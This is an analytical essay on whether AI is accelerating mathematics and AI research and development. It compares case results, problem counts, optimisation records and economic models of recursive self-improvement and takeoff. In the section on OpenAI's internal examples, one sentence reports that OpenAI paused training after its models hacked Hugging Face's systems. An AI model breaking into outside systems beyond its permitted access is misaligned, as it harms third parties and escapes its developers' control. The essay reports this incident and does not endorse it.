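METR's estimate is still better evidence than Anthropic's own figures on code or productivity. METR took no payment, had access to unreleased models, and reached a conclusion less flattering to Anthropic's August report than the company might have liked. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

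### OpenAI's internal examples

OpenAI has described its agents' work mostly through examples and records of how its researchers use them. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored work that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. This gain is easier to interpret than a count of lines of code because it means the same chips produce more text.

A saving like this can also speed up training. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts can take much of the time. If it took half the time of a training run, a 15% increase in generating speed would make the whole run

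1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.15) ≈ 1.07

times as fast, a gain of about 7%. That would be several times the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training, but it would apply only to the reinforcement-learning stage. It is also one successful project, and a company naturally picks its successes as examples. Launching and monitoring the work does not mean that Sol chose the goal or invented the method.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Its pace also depends on decisions that have little to do with its agents' productivity. In September the company said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face's systems, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

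## What the cases share and where they differ

These are the main cases, with short answers on comparison, budgets, checking and human help:

| Case and result | Human comparison | Equal budgets? | Check | What people supplied | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, disproved | 80 years of work, mostly towards a proof | Human hours unknown | Specialists, who rebuilt the proof | The problem, without hints | AI |
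| Jacobian conjecture, refuted in three dimensions | Failed proofs since 1939 | Human hours unknown | Direct calculation, Lean | The problem; other help unknown | AI with an expert |
| Riemann hypothesis, proved | 167 years of attempts | Human hours unknown | Several Lean checkers | Six weeks of expert direction | AI with an expert |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, disproved | Decades of failed candidates | Human hours unknown | Lean for the central theorem | Little reported | AI |
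| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | A nearly linear method from 2000 | Human hours unknown | The three human authors | Checking and simplification | AI |
| Google's matrix kernel, 23% faster | A rule by Google's engineers | No: days against weeks or months | Timing on real chips | The kernel and the scorer | AI |
| Anthropic's training-speed test, 52× | 4× in four to eight hours (estimate) | Claude's time unknown | Timing, correctness checks | The task and slow starting code | AI, by an uncertain margin |
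| nanoGPT record, 1.5% faster for $10,000 | 4% for the same money (estimate) | Equal in money | At least 40 reruns | Two years of earlier records | People |
| nanoGPT optimiser track, 564 steps saved | 690 steps saved | No: agents had no internet access | Eight training runs | A well-tuned baseline | People |
| TasteVal, 2.3× as efficient | Best of two or more experts | Equal in computing | Hidden test data | Tasks, scores and tools | AI |
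| Weak-to-strong training, 97% of the gap closed | 23% by two researchers | No: 800 hours against about 112 | Test scores | Problem, measure, starting points | AI, on small models |
| Choosing training data for five subjects | The same job with human supervision | Partly | Hidden questions | Training program and tests | People on two of three models |

People set the goal in all these cases, and in the training cases they also supplied the measure of success. The amount of other human help varies widely and is easy to underestimate. METR points out that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

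In the training cases, AI systems tended to do best where people had put in the least work beforehand. Claude's lead was largest on the slow code Anthropic used as a starting point, where the human figure is based on an assumed working day at most. Its lead was smaller in TasteVal, where the experts spent a median of 67 hours. Agents fell behind people on nanoGPT, which contestants had been speeding up for two years.

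Mathematics does not follow this pattern, since AI solved these problems even after people had worked on them for decades. A failed attempt at a proof leaves the problem open, and the next person to try can use any methods developed along the way. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture with class field towers, which number theorists had studied since the 1960s. On nanoGPT, however, each record uses up an improvement that the next contestant could have made.

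Individual successes don't show whether a whole field is moving faster. Finding out requires counting solutions across the field, because AI could solve a few famous problems while the total hardly changes, or it could do work that people would soon have done anyway.

### Counting solved problems

In January 2026, Daniel Litt, who later vetted the unit distance disproof, said that AI models were at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto notes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this judgment was obsolete by May.

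djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had a solution. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and eight times the previous record for a full year, which was four.

The ranking comes from the literature, so no AI company chose the problems, and unsolved problems stay on the list. But papers can mention a problem often for reasons other than its importance. They mention the Riemann hypothesis so often partly because many theorems assume it.

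ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having language models judge which of two problems matters more. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 90 of ProofAtlas' top 500 were among the problems solved. Language models' judgments of importance may be odd, but the two rankings use such different methods that the choice of list is unlikely to explain the surge.

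Most AI results are not counterexamples, though the most famous cases suggested that AI is mainly good at finding them. The unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture all turned out to be false. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share of AI results in the October release is almost the same, at 78 of 372, or 21%.

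SBS's *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* reports that, as of 19 November, people had solved without AI 340 of the 1,221 known problems left by Paul Erdős. AI contributed to the solutions of another 72 and solved 18 of those without human help. People took part in the other three quarters. About a sixth of all the solutions therefore involved AI, which began solving these problems in earnest only at the end of 2025, roughly a year earlier.

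In August, METR had done a similar count using five older lists of problems and found only three that AI had helped to solve in 2026. These were the Jacobian conjecture and two problems from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100, one of them only half solved. METR concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated but that the evidence was weak. The autumn results, which came after METR's note, make the evidence much stronger; the Riemann hypothesis alone appears on three of the five lists.

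Large counts of papers or solutions can overstate how much was discovered. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but METR does not treat papers as discoveries. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open problem, opened on 26 November and reported 2,616 solutions within days. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences rather than from the famous lists. Some of the proofs were of known results, and others were valid Lean proofs of incorrectly stated problems.

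### Seven optimisation records

In its August note, METR also looked for acceleration in other fields, taking January 2026 as the point at which AI's effects might become visible. There was a clear jump in computer security. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from six to 39 by early August. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven public series that track improvements to algorithms.

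Two of the series are speed contests that AI agents have entered. On nanoGPT, METR counted five contributions by AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. On CIFAR-10, the image-classification contest, an agent from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. That would be a large gain on nanoGPT, but people had made similar gains on CIFAR-10 before.

The chess program Stockfish has the cleanest record. Every new version plays 20,000 games against the same old version on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on the Elo scale, which rates chess players. A lead of 50 points means an expected score of

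1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.57,

or 57% of the points in a match. By August only one change to the program credited a language model, and it made Stockfish 0.6% faster without adding a measured Elo gain.

Two other series concern mixed-integer programming, the search for the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers. Gurobi, a commercial program for such problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. In MIPLIB, a public library of hard examples, the largest waves of improved solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020. The sixth series is the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia into the smallest file. Its record had not changed since October 2023.

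The seventh series tracks the exponent in the number of steps needed to multiply two very large matrices. People had lowered the best proved bound six times since 2010, but only by 0.0024 in total, to 2.3713. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* has since listed a new bound of 2.25 among the October results. This reduction of about 0.121 is 50 times as large as the previous six combined.

This is the only series whose records are all theorems, so it belongs with the mathematics as much as with the optimisation. The new method is not yet faster on any matrix that people multiply in practice. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, including a slightly faster Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them. So far, the surge seen in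 the theorems does not appear in the series whose records are measured speeds, sizes or scores.

### Why theorems sped up and records did not

METR suggests four possible reasons why the fields differ: in some, people may spend more on AI, the problems may suit language models better, more of the progress may be secret, or the data may be better.

Spending probably explains part of the rise in vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them with Mythos Preview. Spending explains less about mathematics, at least judging by the cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result required very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, while $10,000 produced a 1.5% improvement at best in METR's nanoGPT test. More money per attempt would probably not have helped much in that test, because the agents were running out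 of ideas.

Nobody credits a language model with a Hutter Prize record or with any of Gurobi's speedups. But this may be partly because little has been spent on trying. If few people have seriously set agents to work on these problems, the flat curves are weak evidence of what agents could do.

Optimisation also does not seem to be hard for language models in every case. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts, and AlphaEvolve improved a kernel that Google's engineers had already tuned. A public record is a hard starting point because many of the easiest gains have already been made.

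Secrecy is a more convincing explanation for AI training. Announcing a theorem brings a company prestige and gives away little, but publishing a better training method helps its competitors. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, so outside researchers may get weaker help than the company's own staff. When METR later examined Anthropic's internal data, it found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, although the public records it had studied in August were flat. However, AI companies have little reason to hide a stronger chess program or a better way to compress Wikipedia.

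Gurobi's series has only one point a year and none yet for 2026, so it could be hiding an acceleration. Poor data can't explain why Stockfish shows no acceleration, because there are 20,000 games for every version. The data on optimisation are often better than the data on mathematics. For many of the Erdős problems, METR had to guess when people had solved them, using the dates of the papers cited.

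The cases suggest another explanation, which is that training gains are less permanent than proofs. A proved theorem stays proved, and a wrong proof of another theorem doesn't affect it. An apparent improvement in training may turn out to be noise, as all of GPT-5's gains on nanoGPT did, or it may disappear on a larger model, as the label-correcting method's gain did on Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers therefore have to test each gain again whenever the model, the data or the chips change.

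Another difference is that a famous problem needs only one success, while an accelerating record needs a long series of them. When OpenAI tried its model on 4,000 problems, each solution added a new result to the total. An agent run 4,000 times on nanoGPT would mostly find the same few improvements again, as the apple-picking model predicts.

The improvements also have to outpace what people were already doing. Contestants roughly halved the nanoGPT training time between July 2025 and March 2026. Recursive's record in June improved it by about 3%. The number of such records needed to halve the time is

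ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 23,

so to keep up with the earlier pace, AI agents would have to set one about every ten or eleven days. To bend the curve, they would have to do it more often. Even a steady supply of AI records can therefore leave the overall rate unchanged.

### Failed attempts and missing costs

OpenAI's October release is unusual because the company said how many problems it tried. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63% of these results as full solutions. That would be about 234 problems, or just under 6% of those tried. The rest include special cases and other partial progress.

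Neither percentage is quite a success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved minor problems that do not appear. Some of the most impressive results also came from outside the usual procedure, including the work on the zeros of the zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The difference probably has much to do with which problems the company counted.

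Costs are just as easy to misread. The average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each failed attempt took as long as a successful one, the computing behind each published result was

4,000 / 372 ≈ 10.8

times as much. The rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 would then become about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a new theorem but no longer trivial. OpenAI did not publish the computing used for each problem, so outsiders can't replace the assumption with a real figure.

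In August, OpenAI reported an even lower price, saying the tokens needed to find solutions to ten major problems would have cost about $2,000 in total. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's Noam Brown as saying that it had also tried other major problems without success. The $2,000 does not include those attempts. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours and cost at least $10 million in computing and electricity, according to the estimate in Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. The August figure alone is therefore a poor basis for a research budget.

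The quality of the October manuscripts also varied. About 300 of the 722 came with Lean proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three others and repaired 14, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that some researchers found nonsensical explanations, as well as results that others had already obtained. The number of well-known problems with Lean proofs is therefore a much more reliable measure than the number of manuscripts, which overstates the number of new theorems.

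OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so readers cannot check how much help the model had on the others, even where the theorem is certain. Andrew Sutherland, who checked the Riemann proof, told Scientific American that claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt should count as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the result (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

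One remedy for selective reporting is to choose the problems before anyone tries to solve them. In early 2026 the First Proof challenge set ten research problems, and AI systems confidently produced proofs of all ten. Only two survived expert review, The Sociable reports. Those models are long out of date, but if their developers had been free to announce only the successes, readers would have seen two correct proofs and no wrong ones. In June mathematicians in six cities chose 50 hard problems for Epoch AI, all with solutions that a computer can check. By late September some had been solved, including important ones, but most were still open, according to the Bengali-language outlet Bigganchinta. That count predates OpenAI's October release and needs updating.

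The Riemann hypothesis gives some protection against selection even without a formal list. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that sceptics could reasonably ask whether the earlier famous problems happened to be easy for AI. People had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the result to watch for, so nobody can say that Anthropic picked it afterwards because Claude had solved it. The argument does not address the cost, or how many experts may have worked with AI on equally famous problems without success.

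Reports of such failures are rare. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Left to Solve goes further than the companies by publishing every attempt that agents hand back, with the reason, on a page called the Graveyard. Researchers could use records like these to estimate how AI's chance of success varies with the type of problem, which they can't do from a list of solved problems alone.

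Reporting only the best attempts is more misleading in the training cases than in mathematics. A correct proof remains correct even if the other 999 attempts failed, so leaving out the failures hides only how much effort it took to find. In a speed contest, leaving out the slower results can make a worthless change look like progress. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a program, none of them better than the original, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. The fastest of the 100 will typically seem about half a second faster than the original, which is roughly the improvement in a recent nanoGPT record.

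## Do these results add up to self-improvement?

AI systems already beat experts at parts of AI R&D. If that makes research faster, better models should arrive sooner and make research faster still. This is the usual argument that AI is beginning to improve itself at a growing rate. It requires AI to speed up nearly all the work that limits the pace of research, and the laboratory to have enough chips for its experiments. Each software improvement must also add enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

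*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. This differs from full automation. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down as ideas became harder to find, and progress could speed up for a while with people still making the main decisions.

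### How much of the work AI has to cover

By Amdahl's law, a laboratory that does 80% of its work ten times faster becomes about 3.6 times as fast overall. If the next model did the same 80% a hundred times faster, the overall speedup would rise only to 4.8. To keep accelerating, the laboratory has to hand over more of the remaining work to AI. Cutting the remainder from 20% to 10% raises the maximum overall speedup from 5 to 10.

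One of OpenAI's two signs of fully automated AI R&D is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the usual time. If AI did 80% of the work, no finite speedup would be enough, because the other 20% would still take a fifth of the usual time. If AI did 90%, it would only have to do its share nine times faster. A 52-fold speedup on one task therefore matters less than how much work is left to humans. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research work in August, according to the company's automation index.

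The software itself has a similar limit. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and no further improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, a kernel that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences between processes to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI starts to improve the processes that are limiting it. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs.

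### Whether experiments limit progress

Much of AI research is waiting for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. However many agents a lab has, they cannot run experiments without free chips. The agents also need chips to run, and the share of OpenAI's research computing used by its coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

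How much this limits progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well it can from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Laboratories could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. That would be expensive, so the economists suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

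Small experiments may not be enough either. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme formula,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A to 1,000 then adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips. The true relationship is probably less severe, but if it is anything like this, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually stop making progress, however good they were.

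The main reply is that choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing power they used.

But TasteVal's experiments run one at a time on a single chip. Frontier laboratories run thousands of chips in parallel, and researchers need some results before they know what to try next. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated R&D.

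The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. A laboratory could therefore keep accelerating even if it would slow down with a fixed number of chips. This economic loop is slower than a software loop because people have to build factories, power stations and data centres. Politics can also interrupt it. Local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

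### When growth speeds up

A simple model combines these effects. Let S be software efficiency, so that doubling S halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and experiments. Then

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R.

The growth rate of S is R/S^β, where R is effort and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage gain. If β is 1, the same percentage gain takes twice as much effort once S has doubled.

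When people do all the research, R depends on how many of them the laboratory employs. When AI does it, better software also means more research effort. Suppose R grows as S^m. If m is 0.5, doubling S raises research effort by 41%, and if m is 1, it doubles research effort. The growth rate becomes

S^(m−β),

which rises over time only if m is greater than β. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before.

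With β = 1 and m = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows. With β = 1 and m = 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. If the first took a year, the formula would then give infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years, though real software would reach some limit first.

The case for a large m is that AI, unlike most other technologies, can contribute to the research that improves it. Better software makes AI systems better researchers and lets a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven improvements would sustain themselves and capabilities would advance rapidly without new hardware. Studies of past software progress, including theirs, find that it did not sustain itself, but this does not rule out such an explosion,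 because people did nearly all of that research.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a related model that expresses the same condition with one number, r, which corresponds to m/β. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Two things lower r: researchers make the easiest improvements first, and those working in parallel hinder one another. The model also assumes that returns get worse as software approaches its physical limits, so even an explosion eventually slows down.

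### What the evidence says about β and m

Cunningham and colleagues estimate β from past growth. If software efficiency S grows at a steady rate, the ratio of research effort R to S^β must be constant, so R grows as fast as S^β. S and R have both roughly tripled each year, which makes β about 1.

That estimate is uncertain. Another estimate, which covers all of training rather than only pre-training, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, β would be ln 3 / ln 10, or about 0.48. Evidence from the nanoGPT speedrun is mixed. The human effort needed for a 1% speedup jumped more than tenfold once contestants ran out of published ideas to borrow, but it has recently stayed almost flat, which by itself would put β near 0.

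To estimate m, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling software efficiency should raise a model's score by about 4.5 points, the same as doubling its training compute. If β is 1, research effort must then at least double as well, so each point has to add about

ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.154,

or roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's researchers later estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

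The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate their own productivity and because labour is only part of research effort. But the latest points may be worth much more than the average, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 clearly helped researchers more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the 9% were right, m would be about 0.56, and progress on fixed inputs would slow down if β were 1 but accelerate if β were 0.48.

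TasteVal offers a second way to estimate m. Its compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 index points since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before that. If research effort rises in proportion to this multiplier, and β is 1, the model gives these results:

| Basis for the estimate | m | Time for each doubling of S, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity in Anthropic's poll | 0.56 | 35% longer |
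| TasteVal before December 2025 | 0.29 | 64% longer |
| TasteVal since December 2025 | 0.98 | 1% longer |
| Slow end of TasteVal's recent range (8.8 points) | 0.51 | 40% longer |
| Fast end of TasteVal's recent range (3.1 points) | 1.45 | 27% shorter |

TasteVal's recent trend falls almost exactly on the line between progress that fades and progress that explodes, so small changes in the assumptions change the predicted outcome. The data are too uncertain to show which side of the line AI research is on.

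### From TasteVal to a forecast

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has built a more detailed simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), of a leading laboratory where AI takes over coding, then research taste, and finally all AI R&D. Faster coding matters less and less because the laboratory runs short of chips for experiments. What happens next depends mainly on taste. If better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the one before, the forecasters call it a taste-only singularity.

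With the estimates that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used in December 2025, a taste-only singularity happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. With Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026, the share was 51%. In his estimates, AI's taste doubles about every eight index points. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the eight with TasteVal's 4.6, the share rose to 88%.

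The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance of its arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, because the result needs several assumptions:

- TasteVal's rate since December 2025 continues throughout the period.
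- Taste improves as fast in frontier research, with thousands of chips in parallel, as on small tasks with one chip.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing a problem, improve equally fast.
- Kokotajlo's other estimates are right, although many of them are educated guesses.

The assumption about unmeasured taste looks the weakest. Nearly all models asked to choose between whole research proposals did no better than chance, and models' ability to predict experimental results has improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier. The recent trend is also less than a year old. But no laboratory is known to train its models specifically for experimental taste, and one that did might beat the trend.

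Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the economists' model, where it has a smaller effect because better taste improves only experiments. Let K be the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and E the share that goes on experiments they direct. Each index point makes the AI researchers more productive by a factor γ, which the economists put between 0.15 and 0.3, and makes experiments more productive by ln 2 / 4.6, or 0.151. Progress sustains itself if

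γK + 0.151E > 0.154.

In a fully automated laboratory that splits its money equally between the two, a γ of 0.2 gives about 0.176, which is enough. If people still receive a third of the money and the rest is split equally, the same γ gives only 0.117, and even a γ of 0.3 gives only 0.150. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models in a 2024 estimate, so by this calculation the recent trend in taste would not be enough while people still receive that much of the money.

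Earlier forecasts of this kind are a reason for caution. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a superintelligent AI researcher appears around November 2027 and speeds up research 250-fold, doing in about five months what would take people 95 years. The forecasters later found that their 2025 model of the years before full automation had not properly allowed for diminishing returns. Only 17% of Lifland's simulations in December 2025 had doublings that sped up as quickly as in the 2025 takeoff model.

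Other forecasters have given probabilities without a detailed model. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, for the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since such a system might exist without tripling the growth rate of effective compute.

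### Three futures, and what people still choose

Anthropic describes three possible futures in *When AI builds itself*. In the first, the trend stalls, either because more computing and data stop producing better judgment or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. It considers the second future more likely, in which AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and the supply of computing largely determines the pace. Anthropic doesn't say whether progress in this third future would keep accelerating, which would again depend on whether m exceeds β.

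Some sceptics object that choosing the problems matters most, and that people still do it. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people who spend all their time on the few per cent of the work that sets the direction can oversee far more research than before.

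The second answer supports a large but limited speedup. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the total speedup at 20-fold. The time spent setting the direction is also a poor measure of its importance, because a bad choice can waste months of computing. In Anthropic's next-step test, Claude rarely improved on a researcher's good choice, so people's choices still seem valuable.

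Others doubt that AI has enough new ideas, because agents came up with no fundamentally new methods on TasteVal or in Prime Intellect's nanoGPT runs. If agents can only tune and recombine published methods, progress would seem to accelerate at first, but they would use up the existing ideas faster and then depend on people for more. Still, combining known methods may be enough for a long time if Anthropic is right about how progress usually happens.

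Data could be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, and agents have had mixed results at choosing training data. However, AI systems may learn to design better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which would make data part of the feedback loop.

None of these objections settles the matter. METR (2026) finds the evidence for any one bottleneck less than overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Two of the economists behind the 9% figure wrote that paper, so it isn't an independent opinion, but it explains how they interpret the figure. They take it as a sign that the loop was probably not self-sustaining when they measured it, but not as a guarantee that the same will be true of the next few models.

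### What the mathematical results add

The mathematical results, especially the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, are the best evidence against the claim that AI cannot have new ideas. The lack of inventions in the training tests may therefore be due more to the tests, which offer small, quick rewards for tuning, than to a general inability to invent.

An original proof is easier to recognise than an original training method, so reinforcement learning can reward it more reliably. People had also already chosen which mathematical problems were worth solving, so the proofs are little evidence of whether AI would know which training problem to work on.

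Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future, and expect it mainly in work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. AI could solve old mathematical problems one after another while messier fields hardly change. The events of autumn 2026 fit this description, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that people built better models with more chips, because a list of theorems cannot show how much AI contributed to building those models.

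The theorems have not done much for AI training so far, not even the new methods of multiplying matrices. Progress in AI training has more clearly helped mathematics. METR thinks AI has helped Anthropic improve its models faster, and one of those models then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
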